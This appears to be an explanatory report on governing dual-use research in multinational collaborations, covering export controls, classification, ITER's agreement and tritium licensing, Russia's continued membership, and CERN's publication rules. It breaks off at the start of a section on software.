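# Handling dual-use results in multinational research collaborations

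## Dual-use results and the ways to restrict them

A dual-use result is a finding, method or dataset that has a legitimate purpose but can also help someone cause harm or gain a strategic advantage. In physics, a new way of enriching uranium with lasers could make reactor fuel more efficiently but could also supply material for a bomb. In biology, an experiment that changed a cattle virus so that it infects people would help health authorities know what to watch for, but it would also show an attacker how to make such a virus. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a guide for universities and research institutes, lists both topics among those that could bring research under legal control. In AI, software that recognises faces in video can find a missing child or track a dissident. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2026 that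 research on facial recognition had recently raised such concerns.

The law uses the term more narrowly. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), dual-use items are those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", regardless of who holds them. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasted this approach, common in nuclear policy, with definitions from biology that depend on the user and the context. One of those definitions also covers accidents. A result can therefore be dangerous in the broad sense without appearing on any government's list, or meet a list's technical description even though everyone involved has peaceful aims.

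A government, a funder or the research team itself can restrict dual-use research at four points. It can reject the topic before work starts, or limit access to the data, the laboratory or the drafts during the work. It can also stop or edit the publication, and afterwards control whether people outside the project receive the samples, the code or the unpublished details. Acting early disrupts less work, but the decision then depends on guesses about what the research will find. By the time more is known, a number of people already have the result.

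| Means | Who decides | Moment | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A government | Ideally before the work starts; it then governs access, publication and transfer | Prosecution, loss of security clearance |
| Export control | A national licensing authority | Access by foreigners, publication, later transfer | Fines, prison |
| Trade secrecy | The company that holds the secret | Access, publication and transfer, until the company discloses it | Lawsuits, sometimes prosecution |
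| Funding conditions | The funder | Mostly choice of topic | Loss of the grant |
| Prepublication review | A journal, funder, advisory board or government | Publication | Refusal to publish; often nothing more |
| Redaction | Authors and editors, sometimes under pressure from a reviewer | Publication | Usually nothing of its own |

### Classification and NSDD-189

When a government classifies information, it legally restricts access to people it has cleared and who need the information for their work. Under the US Espionage Act, a person who discloses defence secrets can face up to ten years in prison, and far longer if the recipient is a foreign government.

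American policy on when to classify university science dates to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The Soviet bloc was acquiring Western technology for its armed forces, and officials wanted to know how much of it leaked through universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, led by the physicist Dale Corson, had found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that open scientific communication contributed little. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, therefore leaves the products of fundamental research unrestricted by default, "to the maximum extent possible", and uses classification where national security requires control. Each agency must decide whether to classify research before it awards a grant and must review its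 grants periodically afterward.

The directive defines fundamental research as both basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It does not cover proprietary research, industrial development, or research without federal funding.

The rule is appealing because the government either classifies research or leaves it unrestricted, so scientists know whether their work is restricted. It works less well when an unclassified project produces an unexpected and alarming result. The agency can still classify the work, but it cannot recall data that colleagues abroad have already received.

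The directive forbids other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls rest on statutes. At the time, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, called the directive a milestone, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, later adopted much the same principle for those exports. It exempts technology that arises from fundamental research "and is intended to be published", in the wording of its *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The exemption does not cover controlled technology that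 researchers receive to do the work.

### How export control applies to knowledge

Export control laws require a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or, in some systems, to foreign nationals. The EU's common list largely reproduces what governments have agreed in international bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Most entries describe physical things, such as reactor parts, pathogens, sensors and drones. The list also covers knowledge, under the term "technology", which means the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item.

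Once information counts as technology, sharing it with a colleague outside the EU is an export, whether a researcher emails her a file, puts it on a server she can open, or describes its contents over the telephone. Teaching and advice can also count as "technical assistance", even when the listener lives abroad and is on a short visit to Europe. Assistance that does not itself convey listed technology needs a licence mainly when the authorities warn of a link to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in an embargoed country, or when the provider knows of such a link and has to report it.

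The US Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, unless the person is a US permanent resident. Berkeley Lab's staff compliance page, *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen. A group meeting in California where controlled technology is shared can therefore count as an export to several countries.

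This sounds as if it would catch half of science, and it does not, because the thresholds are specific. One entry on the EU list covers chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones with a resolution of at least 16 bits and a rate above 65 million samples per second. A document on how to reach that speed needs no licence, the European Commission explains, if it leaves out how to reach the resolution as well. Few papers meet the test in full; more often the problem is a passage or two. (For nuclear items the test is looser, and covers any technology "directly associated" with the listed goods.)

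Two exemptions remove most of what remains. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains their current wording. "Basic scientific research" is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena or facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Information is "in the public domain" if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Approving readers case by case counts as a restriction, but requiring a fee or registration does not, provided that anyone may pay or register.

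Both exemptions are narrower than they look. To judge whether research is basic, the European Commission suggests using NASA's scale of technological maturity, which runs from 1 to 9. Work at levels 1 and 2 generally counts as basic, levels 3 and 4 depend on the case, and anything higher does not qualify. This is a rule of thumb, and SIPRI still found a lack of clarity and consistency in how the term is applied. The exemption for public information covers only what is already public. An author who releases controlled technology for the first time without a licence may therefore break the law, although later authors who cite the paper do not.

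In an example from the Commission, a researcher in Europe wants to send an American journal an article containing controlled technology for developing signal analysers. A general authorisation lets exporters send that technology to the United States without applying for an individual licence, but she cannot use it because she knows that the journal will make the article available worldwide. She has to discuss with her national authority whether to cut or amend the controlled passages, restrict access to them, or apply for a licence.

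Even a successful application takes time. Héau (2025), in *The EU Research Security Initiative*, put the wait for a decision or a reply to an inquiry at several days to several months. Each EU member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Under American law, a wilful violation carries up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to a million dollars.

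### Secrets, grants and edited papers

A company can keep a method as a trade secret without involving any government official. It binds its staff and partners by contract and sues if one of them discloses the method; in the United States, theft of a trade secret is also a crime. The motive is usually commercial, though secrecy can also keep a dangerous method out of circulation. The company may drop it whenever disclosure or a sale is more profitable, and secrecy offers no protection against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently. In joint projects, trade secrecy usually takes the form of a contract that lets the industrial sponsor read papers before release and claim exclusive use of the results for a time. The European Commission treats such terms as a sign that the research may not be "basic", so a confidentiality clause that a university signs for commercial reasons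 can weaken its claim to an export exemption.

Funders can act earliest, by refusing to pay for the research. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, supports only work "with an exclusive focus on civil applications", though the Commission has proposed relaxing that rule in the next programme, so it may not apply after 2027. Funders can also stop work already under way. In October 2014, the US government halted federal funding for selected experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or deadly. Withholding money does not, however, stop a laboratory that has another source of income. Some universities also restrict their own research. According to SIPRI, most universities in Germany have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes.

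In prepublication review, a body examines a manuscript for possible misuse before it is published, and may advise or decide. An advisory board can rely only on its reputation and any pressure the funder or journal applies on its behalf, whereas a licensing authority can prosecute. Reviewers often ask for redaction, which means publishing a result without the details needed to reproduce it.

Removing details from a paper postpones the export question to the fourth moment, transfer afterwards. Other scientists may have good reasons to want the missing details, and the obvious remedy is to share them privately with vetted people. But information available only to approved readers is not in the public domain under the EU definition, and details that authors have decided never to publish are hard to describe as "intended to be published" under the American one. If those details meet the technical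 threshold and no other exemption applies, each private transfer across a border may need its own licence.

### One result under several laws

All of these restrictions work fairly well when one country employs the researchers, funds the project and hosts the laboratory, but that is no longer the norm everywhere. Héau notes that 70 per cent of scientific publications in Sweden in 2021 had at least one co-author based abroad.

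Suppose a German and an American university jointly develop a new process for making maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in rockets and uranium centrifuges, and the product meets the specifications on the control list. Both teams know the whole method and want to publish it. The work has a practical aim and the process is not yet public, so neither EU exemption applies and the German team needs a licence. The American definition includes applied research and depends on whether the researchers intend to publish, so the American team may not need a licence.

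In 2012, Dutch officials required an export licence for a paper on H5N1 bird flu, while American officials relied on an advisory board. The case also exposed uncertainty about how export law applies to publishing. The law assumes an exporter and a recipient, and Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* asks who these are when an author sends a manuscript to an editor, the editor forwards it to referees in other countries, and the journal then publishes it. The author, the editor or both could be responsible, and publication could require more than one licence.

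Countries that share a statute can still apply it differently. The EU has one regulation and one list, but national authorities decide on most licences. Héau found that these authorities differ on whether and how the rules apply to files in cloud storage, and on how they control training and instruction. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that it would evaluate the whole regulation and consult research institutes and academia, among others. In the United States, AUECO, an association of university export control officers, pointed out in 2014 that the exemption for fundamental research differed between the export regimes for arms and for dual-use goods, and that it had particular limits for research done abroad. American rules also apply when controlled items move from one foreign country to another, so a European partner can have obligations to both the US government and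 its own for the same file.

Each government can restrict the people and items within its reach, so partners who want to share everything with each other have to satisfy every government's restrictions. But no government alone can stop a partner outside its reach from publishing a result it also holds. If one partner may lawfully publish and does, the others' restrictions no longer keep the result secret. The partners can prevent this only by agreeing in advance, as EU members have done for classified information, which none of them may declassify without the originator's written consent.

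Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits their developers intend, can also produce dual-use results. A method that makes a system follow its developers' intentions more reliably can also make it more capable for anyone who has the method. Countries or companies that pooled such findings would have to agree on who may see them, who may publish them and whose law applies.

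## ITER: shared fusion research under national export law

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Five of these seven members have nuclear weapons or, in the EU's case, include a country that does. The members nevertheless share most of the research, which they can do because in the 1950s governments stopped treating magnetic fusion, the technique that ITER uses, as a military secret.

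### Why magnetic fusion became public

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium. By the early 1950s, American, British and Soviet scientists were secretly trying to control it. One worry was that the large numbers of neutrons from a working reactor could turn uranium into plutonium for bombs. But the hot fuel, a gas of charged particles called a plasma, leaked out of magnetic traps much faster than the researchers had hoped, and no country was close to a reactor. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb programme, lectured openly on Soviet fusion experiments at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. The United States and Britain declassified their magnetic fusion research in 1958, in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva that September where all three countries presented results.

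Governments kept inertial confinement fusion secret for decades longer than magnetic fusion, for a technical reason. Fuel at around 100 million degrees releases more energy than it loses only if its density, multiplied by the time it keeps its heat, exceeds roughly 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A magnetic reactor meets this condition with thin fuel that keeps its heat for a relatively long time. ITER's plasma should contain about 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, some 250,000 times fewer than the air in a room, and has to hold its heat for a few seconds. In inertial confinement, lasers compress a small pellet to 10³¹ particles per cubic metre or more, and the fuel burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it flies apart.

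In indirect drive, a form of inertial confinement fusion, lasers heat the inside of a tiny metal cylinder, and X-rays from its walls compress a pellet of fusion fuel. A hydrogen bomb works in much the same way on a larger scale, using X-rays from a fission explosion to compress its fusion fuel. Computer codes and measurements that help design the pellet can therefore help design a weapon. The US Department of Energy kept most information about indirect drive classified until December 1993, and some of the codes and designs are still secret.

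ITER's tritium fuel is more sensitive than its tokamak, the ring-shaped magnetic machine at its centre, no part of which closely resembles a bomb. A few grams of tritium increase the yield of a fission weapon, and countries with such weapons have to keep replacing their tritium because half of any stock decays in about twelve years.

Fusion scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union had been publishing for a generation when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985. The two leaders called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion. The ITER Organization treats their statement as the decisive political push for the project.

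### What the members agreed in 2006

The members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) in Paris on 21 November 2006. In the preamble, they promise to share scientific and technological benefits equally for fusion research, but make a looser promise to share other benefits "on an equitable basis".

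Article 10 requires the ITER Organization, which is building the reactor and will run it, to publish its scientific results or make them widely available "after a reasonable period of time". The delay gives inventors time to apply for patents, which they could lose by publishing first. The article sets no maximum delay and makes no exception for results that turn out to be dangerous.

Under Article 20, members may use the material, equipment and technology that they receive or generate through ITER only for peaceful purposes. They may not pass any of it to a third party for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful uses. Members may use whatever they develop independently as they like. A country with a weapons programme could hardly have signed without this freedom. Nothing in the Agreement requires a member to transfer anything contrary to its national export control laws.

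That last rule settles most conflicts in advance. National export laws override the promise to share, so a government can refuse a licence without breaking the Agreement. More than thirty governments can do this, because each EU country issues its own licences. The rule's wording protects only the members, which leaves a small gap because the duty to publish falls on the ITER Organization. ITER's internal guidance closes the gap by treating national export law as supreme for both. *Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D* (Hollis and Maynard, 2015), a manual for American researchers by two Los Alamos National Laboratory staff members, quotes that guidance.

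Under Article 6, the ITER Council, on which every member sits, needs unanimity to adopt a non-proliferation policy or to propose that international export control bodies add an ITER technology to their lists. One member can block either step, but it cannot stop another member from restricting its own exports, so national law still governs exports if the Council deadlocks. The Council's rules on managing intellectual property and disseminating information are easier to pass. Members first seek consensus and, if that fails, vote with weights that reflect their contributions, so they could outvote a reluctant partner on how ITER publishes.

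The Agreement sets up no classification procedure and gives no official the power to declare a result secret. It also creates no security clearances or inspections to check peaceful use. Members who suspect misuse can consult each other, ask for mediation, or go to arbitration if both sides agree. The ITER Organization has a Publication Board and an Intellectual Property Board, which it describes in *Intellectual property*, and it reviews documents for export control. The boards mostly apply limits that governments and owners have already set.

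### Who may use the know-how

An annex to the Agreement divides intellectual property into background knowledge, which a partner owned beforehand or developed outside the project, and generated knowledge, which comes out of the project. A partner owns the knowledge it generates and must tell the others about it. The other partners' rights to use the knowledge depend on the purpose.

| Knowledge supplied by a member | Building and running ITER | Members' public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
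|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free licence | Free licence | Licence on terms no worse than outsiders get | Encouraged |
| Background, not confidential | Free licence | Free licence for research institutes and universities | Best efforts to offer the part or a licence | Encouraged |
| Background, confidential | Free licence, with a duty of confidentiality | Best efforts to sell a licence or the finished part | Best efforts to offer the part or a licence | Encouraged |

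A supplier's obligations on background knowledge apply only if it has built that knowledge into something for ITER, and most apply only if the project needs the knowledge, for example to operate or repair the part. A company that supplies a pump does not have to disclose all its technical records. Other members do not automatically learn a trade secret because ITER uses it, and often the most they can do is buy the finished part. The ITER Organization must keep marked information confidential and pay damages if it misuses it.

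For non-members the rules are stricter. The Council must decide unanimously on what terms anyone may license ITER's generated knowledge to them.

The free licences are irrevocable, and all licences survive if a member withdraws. Without this rule, a departing supplier could leave the others with a machine they had no right to repair. The departing member also keeps its rights to what the others have contributed. Any member except the host, Euratom (the EU's atomic energy community), has been able to give notice of withdrawal since the Agreement had been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction costs.

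### A tritium system from the United States

A fusion plasma burns only a small part of its fuel. Pumps remove the rest, mixed with other gases, and ITER needs a system to recover the unburned deuterium and tritium and send them on for separation. The United States is responsible for this exhaust system, and its technology needed clearance under American export rules before the other members could see it.

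In October 2007 BIS classified the system as EAR99, the category for goods and technology that it regulates but does not name on its control list. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) reproduces the decision. EAR99 items often need no licence, but Oak Ridge, which manages the American share of ITER, warned suppliers that some of the partners' technical representatives had ties to institutions of concern and that extra requirements then applied. This may be why Los Alamos still obtained a licence for the exhaust technology. The licence ran from 2009 to 2019 and covered the ITER Organization, all ratified member nations and their technical representatives.

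Other parts of the tritium plant are on the control list. In the version that Hollis and Maynard checked in February 2017, one entry covers plants that produce, recover or handle tritium, along with some of their equipment, such as systems that store hydrogen isotopes in metal hydrides. Another entry covers columns that separate hydrogen isotopes by distillation at very low temperatures, but only if they meet all four of its conditions. One condition is an inner diameter of at least 30 centimetres and a length of at least 4 metres, which excludes small laboratory columns.

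Separate entries on the list control the related technology, and Los Alamos obtained two more licences for it, both running for ten years from 2011. One covered ITER's fuel-cycle technology, and the other covered a method for finding hazards in the tritium plant. Although the second was for safety work, it was needed because the analysis applied to the plant as a whole, and the list restricts knowledge of how to operate a tritium plant.

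Each licence named every ITER member, including China and Russia, so Los Alamos did not need a new one each time an engineer sent a drawing to another member's laboratory, as long as the licence covered the drawing.

Suppose an American contractor builds part of the exhaust system with a patented valve, a secret recipe for a membrane, and a control method it invents on the job. The contractor declares the valve and the recipe as background knowledge when it signs the contract. Once the system is in France, the ITER Organization may use all three to run and repair it. A public laboratory in South Korea may use the valve design and the control method in its own fusion research without paying, but it may have to buy the membrane as a finished part. A Korean company that wants the control method for a commercial reactor can demand a licence on terms at least as good as other customers get.

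The right to use an invention is separate from permission to send its drawings across a border. If the US government decided that one member should not receive controlled details of the membrane, Article 20 would let it withhold them, even though Article 10 provides for equal treatment. If a member's weapons laboratory copied the control method for a military tritium plant, that would violate the peaceful-use rule, but the other members would have to discover it themselves. If that member then withdrew, it would keep its licences, and presumably also its duty to use the technology peacefully, because withdrawal leaves existing obligations in place.

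The American team may also want to publish. Hollis and Maynard described two ways to clear a paper on controlled tritium technology. The funding agency can record that the work is fundamental research under NSDD-189, the 1985 directive, and approve its release, or ITER's own export review can approve it. If neither applies, the team needs a licence and may share the results only with the recipients named in the licence. Hollis and Maynard reported that ITER's process had cleared many research activities without restriction. Oak Ridge took a similar position, that published designs are free of control but later refinements and production know-how may not be.

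Export control classifications can change during a project. In October 2013 BIS removed fourteen nuclear entries from its list because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for them. Los Alamos had assessed its tritium work against the old list in 2012. When staff reviewed the assessment in 2015, they found that two of the entries were gone and had to ask the laboratory's export control office why. The Department of Energy has separate rules, which exempt fusion reactors but cover some systems for separating hydrogen isotopes. One tritium plant can therefore involve three American agencies, as well as the laws of other ITER members.

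### Russia since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained the arrangement. In April, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/576* banned EU, Euratom and national programmes from supporting Russian bodies under majority state ownership or control, but exempted cooperation under the ITER Agreement. National authorities can also authorise civil nuclear cooperation, particularly in research, despite a parallel ban on public contracts with Russian suppliers.

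The EU had few alternatives, because the Agreement lets members leave but has no clause for expelling one. Alice Teodorescu Måwe, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, raised Russia's full membership with the European Commission in May 2025. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, she called it deeply problematic but acknowledged that, in practice, excluding one party would endanger the whole project. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, answered that a state can leave only voluntarily, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, a Turkish summary of a Euronews report.

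Russia is also hard to replace because of how the members pay for ITER. Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 per cent each, but Nuclear Engineering International notes that members mostly deliver components instead of cash. Russia's share includes one of the large ring magnets, panels for the reactor's inner wall, and gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves, according to the ITER Organization's *Member visit* (2026). Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said in St Petersburg in December 2026 that the project could not go on without Russia, according to *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) in the Russian online newspaper Век.

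Work on ITER has continued, but with friction. In an interview carried by Energy Daily, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, admitted to "some difficulties" from the tension between Russia and the West. *Moscow "assures us of their full support", says nuclear fusion project*, from Research Professional News, reports that the EU's auditors suggested Russian involvement would cause delays and raise costs, which ITER disputed. *38th ITER Council* (ITER Organization, 2026) records that all seven members sent senior representatives to the Council meeting in June 2026. The following month, Russia's science minister toured the site and called ITER "a unique space of trust".

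Critics have reason to doubt that phrase. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary, objects that organisations affiliated with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute also work for Russia's defence sector. It contrasts ITER with CERN, the particle physics laboratory that ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024, but concedes that the two differ legally. *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Rosatom, the state nuclear company that makes parts for ITER, helps produce both nuclear and conventional weapons.

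The peaceful-use rule depends heavily on trust, because ITER has no inspectors and the same organisation can work on both a fusion magnet and a military contract. None of this shows that ITER technology has reached a Russian weapon. Other governments can still refuse to license new exports to Russia, but they cannot revoke its rights to the knowledge that the project has generated.

Russia also has a say in who joins ITER and how long the project lasts. Britain decided in 2023 not to rejoin Euratom, through which it had belonged to ITER. Any new formal tie would need the consent of every member, including Russia, according to *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (Science|Business, 2023). The members face a harder vote on extending the ITER Agreement, which they must decide unanimously by 2036. The Agreement runs for 35 years from 2007, and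 its last five years are for shutting the reactor down, unless the members and France agree on a shorter period. But ITER will run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel it needs for its main experiments, only by 2039, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Without an extension, the members would have at most a short time for those experiments.

### Would nearer payoffs end the sharing?

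The members may share so readily because ITER will yield nothing worth hiding for years. It will not supply electricity to the grid, and its main experiments are more than a decade away. History gives this explanation some support. Governments opened magnetic fusion research when it looked far from any use, but kept research on the bomb-like route closed. The annex follows the same logic in that knowledge is free for public research, but users may have to pay to apply it commercially.

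Private fusion companies hope to reach the market much sooner, so what they publish helps show whether the prospect of profit stops companies from sharing research. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the physics of its planned SPARC tokamak in a set of journal papers in 2020 and test results for its main type of magnet in 2024. It keeps much of its manufacturing know-how proprietary. Helion Energy, which has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028, has published far less about how its machines perform. Two companies are a small sample, and outsiders cannot measure what either withholds, but Commonwealth's choice suggests that a company seeking profit may still share some of its research. A company can publish the physics to convince investors and regulators while protecting the methods that would let a rival build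 the same machine. Commonwealth also benefits from openness, since SPARC's designers relied on decades of published tokamak data.

The military side of the objection is weaker, because tritium is useful for weapons today. The United States still licensed controlled tritium technology to every ITER member. But several members already had weapons programmes and experience with tritium, so the licences probably provided less new knowledge than one would assume from the list of recipients.

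ITER has also brought some commercial benefits already. Harici reports that Russia, to make ITER's magnets, set up a plant in Glazov that can produce 30 tonnes of superconductor a year. Britain stayed out of Euratom partly because it had missed out on large construction contracts. The members handle this competition by dividing up the manufacturing, so that each builds up industry at home and none has to hand over all its production secrets. Dividing the work is expensive and slow, but it gives every member a reason to stay.

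The members signed these terms in 2006, when commercial fusion looked further away, and may be less willing to accept them now. During a visit in September 2026, Jørgensen said he wanted the EU to be the first to commercialise fusion, according to the ITER Organization's *European Commission visit*. Europe must still license what it generates for ITER to the other six members, including for commercial use. But it can do its most valuable work outside the project, and the annex gives the others no claim to that work unless Europe builds the result into a part for ITER.

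## CERN: open publication and no military work

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France, near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. It now runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring. CERN's founders chose a subject with little military use and promised to publish the results. They therefore avoided most of the detailed rules that ITER's members needed because they were sharing tritium technology and expected commercial returns.

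### What Article II requires

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work essentially related to it. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the theoretical physicist John Ellis says the French version of the military clause is plainer, and translates it as "refrains from any activity for military purposes".

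CERN's commitments to publish openly and to do no military work support each other. A defence ministry that pays for research usually wants a say in who reads it, and CERN cannot offer that. The duty to publish has no exception for dangerous results and, like ITER's, no deadline. But it covers only results, so Article II does not oblige CERN to give anyone a chip or its design files.

The security exception is in Article III. Member states must help people and technical information move between them for CERN's purposes, but a state need not share information if it considers that doing so would harm its security. A government can therefore withhold its own information from CERN, but the Convention gives it no right to stop CERN from publishing.

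Article II binds CERN but not the readers of its papers, so a weapons designer may use a CERN paper like anyone else. ITER's members, by contrast, promised to use what they receive only for peaceful purposes. Ellis reports that CERN's cooperation agreements with non-member countries similarly allow only non-military use of the results. That restriction probably matters most for equipment and unpublished know-how, since nobody can enforce limits on how people use a public paper.

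### Why the founders chose high-energy physics

In the early 1950s, governments associated nuclear research mainly with bombs and reactors. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, and France was building up a reactor programme. Some early proposals for a European laboratory included a reactor. With a reactor, the partners would have had to decide who could see the designs and who would keep the plutonium. West Germany could hardly have taken part, because the Allied powers barred it from reactor work until 1955.

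A large accelerator raised none of these problems, and it was too expensive for any one country in Western Europe. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons of about 2 million electronvolts each, which keep a chain reaction going. The Convention provided for one machine of 600 million electronvolts and another of more than 10 billion, or about 300 and 5,000 times as much. Collisions at those energies create particles that mostly decay in a tiny fraction of a second, and neither a reactor nor a bomb depends on these particles.

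Accelerators did have some military potential. In the same years, an American team at Livermore in California was secretly developing one to make plutonium and tritium by firing particles at a target that would release neutrons. But that method needs a far more intense beam than physicists use to study individual collisions, and the United States gave up the project.

The civilian purpose also helped politically. In June 1953, Geneva voted by more than two to one against an initiative to keep the laboratory out of the canton. The laboratory's opponents had feared for Swiss neutrality. CERN's founding members included neutral Sweden and Switzerland, communist Yugoslavia, and several NATO countries. They probably could not all have agreed on who should have access to a shared reactor programme.

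The founders avoided having to restrict individual results later by restricting the topic. CERN has needed no classification office, no security clearances for its physicists, and no rule about which member may see which finding. The tradeoff was that CERN left reactor research to national programmes and, from 1957, to Euratom. A group whose purpose is to study reactors, or anything else with direct military value, cannot copy this solution without giving up its subject.

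### How ATLAS and CMS approve a paper

CERN's experiments do keep some things confidential. The two largest, ATLAS and CMS, are collaborations of several thousand people each. Each collaboration built and runs a detector on the LHC, and neither lets its members announce a result on their own.

A small team does each analysis, usually "blind". It uses simulations and data in which it expects no signal to decide which collisions to count, and only then looks at the data where a new particle might appear. Otherwise the team might adjust its criteria, perhaps without noticing, until a random fluctuation looked like a discovery. Colleagues from outside the team review the method. The draft then goes to the whole collaboration, and the team has to answer any member's objections. Once the collaboration's leaders approve the paper, it goes to a journal and appears online as a preprint at about the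 same time.

This confidentiality helps keep unreviewed claims from becoming public, as one did in April 2011, when someone posted the abstract of an internal ATLAS note on a physics blog. It described a possible sign of the Higgs boson, the particle the LHC experiments were looking for, at a mass of 115 billion electronvolts. ATLAS had not yet reviewed the claim, and the signal disappeared when physicists looked at more data. The experiments found the Higgs the following year at about 125 billion electronvolts. The leak embarrassed the collaboration but put nobody in danger. ATLAS and CMS also keep unfinished results from each other so that they can check each other's work independently.

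The collaborations share credit by listing all qualified members alphabetically as authors on every paper, including papers on analyses they had no part in. They do this because no analysis would be possible without the people who built the detector and wrote its software. Newcomers to ATLAS qualify by doing technical work for the collaboration over about a year. A joint 2015 ATLAS and CMS paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors.

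CERN requires its scientific publications to be immediately available to everyone, and has extended its policy of openness to software and hardware. Data from the LHC experiments come out later. Under a policy they adopted in 2020, each experiment starts releasing data in a form suitable for research about five years after collecting them, and aims to release the full set by the time it closes. The delay gives the people who built the detector the first chance to use its data. It would be a poor way to protect a dangerous dataset, since thousands of people in dozens of countries already have access.

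This process includes no security review. Colleagues check whether a result is correct and whether the right people get credit, but nobody has to consider what a hostile reader could do with it. That is reasonable for a result like the mass of the Higgs boson. But CERN's long record of open publication is weak evidence of how well its procedures would handle a dangerous result, because they have rarely, if ever, had to handle one.

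### Nuclear materials and controlled chips

CERN keeps thorium, uranium and plutonium for its experiments. At its n_TOF facility, researchers measure how neutrons react with different nuclei, including those of uranium and plutonium. Engineers use such measurements to design reactors and plan the treatment of nuclear waste, but weapons designers need the same kind of data. CERN publishes the measurements anyway. The harm is probably small, since countries with nuclear weapons have made similar measurements for decades.

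Nuclear material needs closer control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert it to weapons. IAEA treaties do not bind CERN directly because CERN is not a state, but it helps its hosts, France and Switzerland, meet their own obligations. In 2023 CERN published its first Nuclear Safeguards Policy, which requires staff to justify any use of nuclear material and to use as little as possible. The policy put existing practice into writing, and CERN was still drafting the detailed procedures when it announced the policy.

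Electronics raise the question of dual use more often. Chips near the collisions have to survive intense radiation, as do chips in military satellites and missiles. In a 2024 rule on such chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security linked their supply to national defence. Export controls cover chips designed or rated to withstand a total dose of 5,000 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. Chips for the innermost layers of the upgraded LHC detectors have to withstand roughly a thousand times as much. Their purpose is purely scientific, but the control list describes chips by what they can do, regardless of purpose.

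CERN's *Meyrin_exp_US*, a set of shipping instructions, shows what physicists then have to do. Exports from CERN's Swiss site need authorisation from the Swiss government. The person who ships a radiation-tolerant chip enters its control-list number and declares that nobody will use it in missiles. What happens next depends on the destination:

- For 29 countries, including the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe, a standing Swiss licence covers all dual-use goods, whether or not they come back.
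- For most other countries, a second standing licence covers radiation-tolerant chips only, and only for temporary shipments. It excludes five former Soviet republics and any country under Swiss sanctions.
- For anything else, CERN has to apply for a specific licence and supply a certificate from the end user.

The list of 29 omits Israel, Romania, Serbia and Slovakia, which are CERN member states, and China and India, whose institutes help build the detectors. A physicist in Beijing can be an author on every CMS paper, but CERN would still need a specific licence to send her a controlled chip to keep.

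Somebody has to check whether goods need a licence, even when they turn out not to. On a shipping form from CERN (2018), the technically responsible person certifies that they have compared the goods with the Swiss control lists. Partners must also follow their own national rules. Berkeley Lab's *Research Collaborations Here and Abroad* illustrates the American rules with the laboratory's work on magnets for the LHC upgrade.

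### Software, AI and outside partners

Software is harder to control than chips because CERN gives much of it away. CERN released the code for the World Wide Web to the public in 1993. Geant4, which CERN developed with other laboratories, simulates how particles pass through matter and is free to download. Hospitals use it to plan radiation treatment, and a defence laboratory can use it to study how radiation damages a satellite.

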